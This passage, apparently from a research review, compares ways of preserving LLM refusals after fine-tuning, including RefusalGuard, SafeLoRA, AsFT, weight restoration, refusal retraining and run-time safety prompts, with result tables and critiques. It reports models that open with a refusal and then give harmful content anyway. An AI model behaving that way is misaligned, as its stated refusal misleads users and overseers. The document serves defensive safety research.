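| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 42% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RefusalGuard | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 24% | 79.3% |

On the main measure, RefusalGuard prevented most of the harm but lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Results were similar for Llama fine-tuned on medical questions or general instructions.

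But the two safety measures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the Llama model trained with RefusalGuard refused 96.5% of AdvBench requests, while the judge rated 24% of its replies as highly harmful. At least a fifth of the replies must have been counted as both. The judge may have been wrong, or some replies may have opened with a refusal and then given the harmful content anyway. Tian and colleagues saw the second pattern in a coding model after deliberately harmful training. For 32 requests, the model had at least a 0.9 probability of opening with a refusal, yet 22 of the replies went on to give harmful content. If the harmfulness ratings are more accurate, RefusalGuard only roughly halved the problem.

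The GSM8K comparison also changes two things at once, because LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard edits representations. A separate test on Llama varied only the penalty. Harmful requests succeeded 41% of the time without the penalty, 12% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 7% with $\lambda = 0.5$, while the usefulness score fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and then 0.749. This test is better evidence of the penalty's own effect, although it seems to have used the paper's main setting, which trains on ten harmful examples.

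SaLoRA, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues describe it, is designed to preserve the model's internal activations on safety prompts. A related method, *AsFT*, constrains the weights instead. It treats the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights as a safe direction and limits weight changes at right angles to it, because such changes quickly weakened refusals.

### Projecting the update after training

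SafeLoRA uses the same difference in weights, but only once training has finished. It needs no safety data and no further training. For each weight matrix that LoRA has updated, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compute

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

where $W_{\text{aligned}}$ comes from the released chat model and $W_{\text{base}}$ from its base model. They treat the space that $V$ spans as the safety subspace. The standard matrix for projecting an update $\Delta W$ onto that space is

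$$\hat C = V\left(V^{\top}V\right)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

Since this is slow to compute, they mainly use a faster substitute:

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\|V\|_F}$$

$\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. Building the substitute took less than a hundredth of a second, compared with about two seconds for the standard matrix.

SafeLoRA then checks how much the projection would change the direction of the update. It replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$ only if

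$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\; C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|C\Delta W\|_F} < \tau$$

The left side is the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A low value means much of the update lies outside the supposed safety subspace. For Llama-2 trained on chat summaries, Hsu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.35, which projected about 11% of the updates.

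Projection restored most of the refusals Llama-2 lost when fine-tuned on harmless data. After training on Alpaca, it lowered the model's average harmfulness score on Qi's requests from 2.25 to 1.09 out of 5. After training on chat summaries, it lowered the score from 1.27 to 1.06 without making the summaries worse. Llama 3 8B had lost few refusals from training on the same summaries, and projection barely changed its score, from 1.16 to 1.15.

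It is less clear that the method works by keeping a safe part of the update. The substitute $C$ also changes the size of what it keeps, so it is not a true projection. Suppose $V$ is a two-by-two diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 0.2 and 0.1. The standard formula would leave every update unchanged, because the columns of $V$ span the whole space. The substitute would shrink an update to about 18% of its size in one direction and 4% in the other. Alignment usually changes weights only slightly, so real updates probably shrink a lot too.

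One result from Hsu and colleagues fits that explanation. They trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and then projected every update. The resulting model scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the original model's 1.058 and 6.31. Deleting the updates would have had the same effect. A useful control would be to delete the 11% of updates that SafeLoRA selects in the chat-summary experiment and check whether refusals recover equally well.

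The threshold test also doesn't distinguish updates that strengthen the alignment changes from updates that reverse them, because it measures only whether an update lies in the same space as those changes. An update equal to $-V$ would turn the aligned model back into the base model, yet the standard projection would leave this update unchanged, giving it a similarity of 1, the highest possible score.

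Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues retested SafeLoRA on four models, using their 1,840 harmful requests. The table gives results for the two tasks with longer answers, using the checkpoint with the best task accuracy for each method.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful replies, LoRA | Harmful replies, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 1B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
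| Mathematics | Llama 8B | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics | Qwen 4B | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematics | Qwen 8B | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Science | Llama 1B | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Science | Llama 8B | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Science | Qwen 4B | 75.3% | 76.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Science | Qwen 8B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

On mathematics, SafeLoRA made all four models safer and improved the Qwen models' accuracy. On science questions, it made both 8-billion-parameter models more harmful and less accurate. Choosing the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint instead of the most accurate one didn't fully solve this, as Qwen 8B still gave harmful replies 6.6% of the time and its accuracy fell to 67.8%.

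SafeLoRA appeared to help most after multiple-choice training, where the share of Qwen 4B's replies judged unsafe fell from 48.7% to 5.8%. Much of the high starting rate came from the judge marking one-letter replies as unsafe. SafeLoRA's projection made the replies more coherent, which is a real improvement, but only part of the drop reflects better refusal.

### Restoring weights and retraining refusals

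Another way to repair a fine-tuned model is to copy back some of its original weights. Yang and colleagues use a small set of harmful prompts, for example 256, to measure how the original model internally represents requests that it refuses. They calculate which weights in the fine-tuned model would have to change to restore those representations, and copy those weights from the original. They then roll some of them back to their fine-tuned values to protect performance on the task.

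Across 125 fine-tuned models, this lowered the average harmfulness rate from 33.25% to 1.74%, with a 2.93% loss in task performance. But the researchers had added harmful examples to the training data of 100 of those models. In the 25 trained only on harmless data, the average rate before recovery was about 4.7%, roughly one point above the original models. The largest increases came from training models to write shell commands, which raised Mistral 7B's rate from 11.7% to 21.3% and Qwen 7B's from 2.4% to 4.7%. The overall average is therefore weak evidence of how much the method helps after ordinary fine-tuning, because most of the models trained only on harmless data had lost little safety.

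*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* starts from a similar idea, that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it. This is consistent with the routing account, in which a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests. The paper's method selectively makes harmful answers less likely while trying to preserve performance on the fine-tuning task.

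The simplest repair is a short second round of training on refusals. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 to 50 examples for this. When they repaired four Llama models that had been trained on 5,000 examples, most scores on general tests changed by less than 4 points. But one model's score fell by 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no reading questions, so even a small repair can damage other skills.

### Adding a safety prompt at run time

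*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu et al., 2024) proposes fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt, which is a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, and adding the prompt only when people use the model. If the prompt accompanies thousands of ordinary task answers during training, the model may learn to answer the user whenever the prompt is present. Leaving it out avoids teaching the model to do this, so the prompt may keep more of its original effect.

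The method takes almost no extra effort, but it only works if the developer controls the prompt. A company that runs its own chatbot can add the safety prompt to every conversation, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. The harmfulness rate may be much lower with the safety prompt than without it, so a developer who plans to release the weights should measure both.

Starting replies with an apology partly restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' models, but it is less practical. Starting every reply this way would probably make the model decline many harmless requests too, so a developer would need a separate program to decide which replies should start with an apology.

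### What each method costs

The table compares the methods' requirements and their reported effects on performance. The performance figures come from different tests, so they show only roughly what to expect.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work | Reported change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training settings | Control of the training settings | Several trial runs | From 0.3 lower to 0.4 higher on MT-Bench |
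| Weight averaging | Weights during training | A running average of the weights | From 0.1 lower to 0.4 higher on MT-Bench |
| RefusalGuard | Weights and internal representations | Finding the refusal directions | 2 to 4 points lower in mathematics |
| SafeLoRA | Base, aligned and fine-tuned weights | A short calculation | From 8 points lower to 6 points higher in the retest above |
| Copying back weights | Aligned and fine-tuned weights | Harmful prompts and gradient calculations | 2.93% lower on average |
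| Retraining refusals | Fine-tuned weights, or a service that allows a second round | 10 to 50 safety examples | Mostly small, with one loss of 10.6 points |
| Safety prompt at use | Control of the prompt | A longer prompt | No change to the weights |

Customers of a closed fine-tuning service usually can't see the weights, so they can't use most of these methods. They can still add safety examples, use a safety prompt and adjust whatever settings the service offers. With open weights, LoRA with a moderate learning rate is a sensible start, since it takes little compute and may leave no serious damage to repair. If the model still refuses less reliably in tests, training it on a small set of refusals is easier than using the methods that require internal measurements.

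### When the developer wants to change values

These methods mostly treat the original aligned model as the standard of safe behavior. That makes sense for a mathematics tutor, whose developer wants to change only its mathematics. But a developer who trains a model to defend a political position wants it to differ from the original, at least in its opinions.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between aligned and base weights reflects the instruction training that turns a base model into an assistant, as well as refusals. It probably also includes the developer's choices about neutrality, since Tam found that the aligned version of Llama 3.1 wrote much less partisan text than the base version. A method that uses this difference as a guide to safety therefore can't separate refusing malware requests from avoiding opinions.

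SafeLoRA could undo part of a wanted change in values, although this is an inference from how the method works and none of the experiments above tested it. If the new opinions require updates outside the space that $V$ spans, those updates will have a low similarity score, and SafeLoRA will remove or shrink them. *AsFT* could resist the same updates during training. If the opinions require reversing the original neutrality training, the updates may lie inside that space and pass the similarity test. But updates that reverse refusal training could also pass, so the developer might keep the new opinions and still lose refusals.

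Limiting the overall change to the weights, through a lower learning rate or stronger averaging, could weaken the shift in opinion along with the damage to refusals. A method might then look safe only because the model has learned less. To compare methods fairly, a developer should adjust the training until each method produces the same change in opinion, then measure how many hazardous requests the models refuse.

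Methods that locate refusals with specific prompts offer more control. A developer using RefusalGuard could identify the refusal directions from requests for malware, weapons and fraud, and leave out questions that only ask for a political view. If the model represents danger and political sensitivity separately, the penalty should then let its political opinions change fairly freely. Frank found this separation in models from three of four developers. In models where the two are closely linked, protecting refusals of dangerous requests would probably also preserve some of the political sensitivity.

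The same choice matters when copying back weights, because including contested political questions among the harmful prompts may bring back the original model's reluctance to answer them. Yang and colleagues' rollback step could help, since a developer could make expressing the intended opinions the task to protect. Retraining on a few carefully chosen refusals offers similar control with less work. A safety prompt that names specific dangers and doesn't ask for neutral answers leaves the trained opinions in the weights unchanged.
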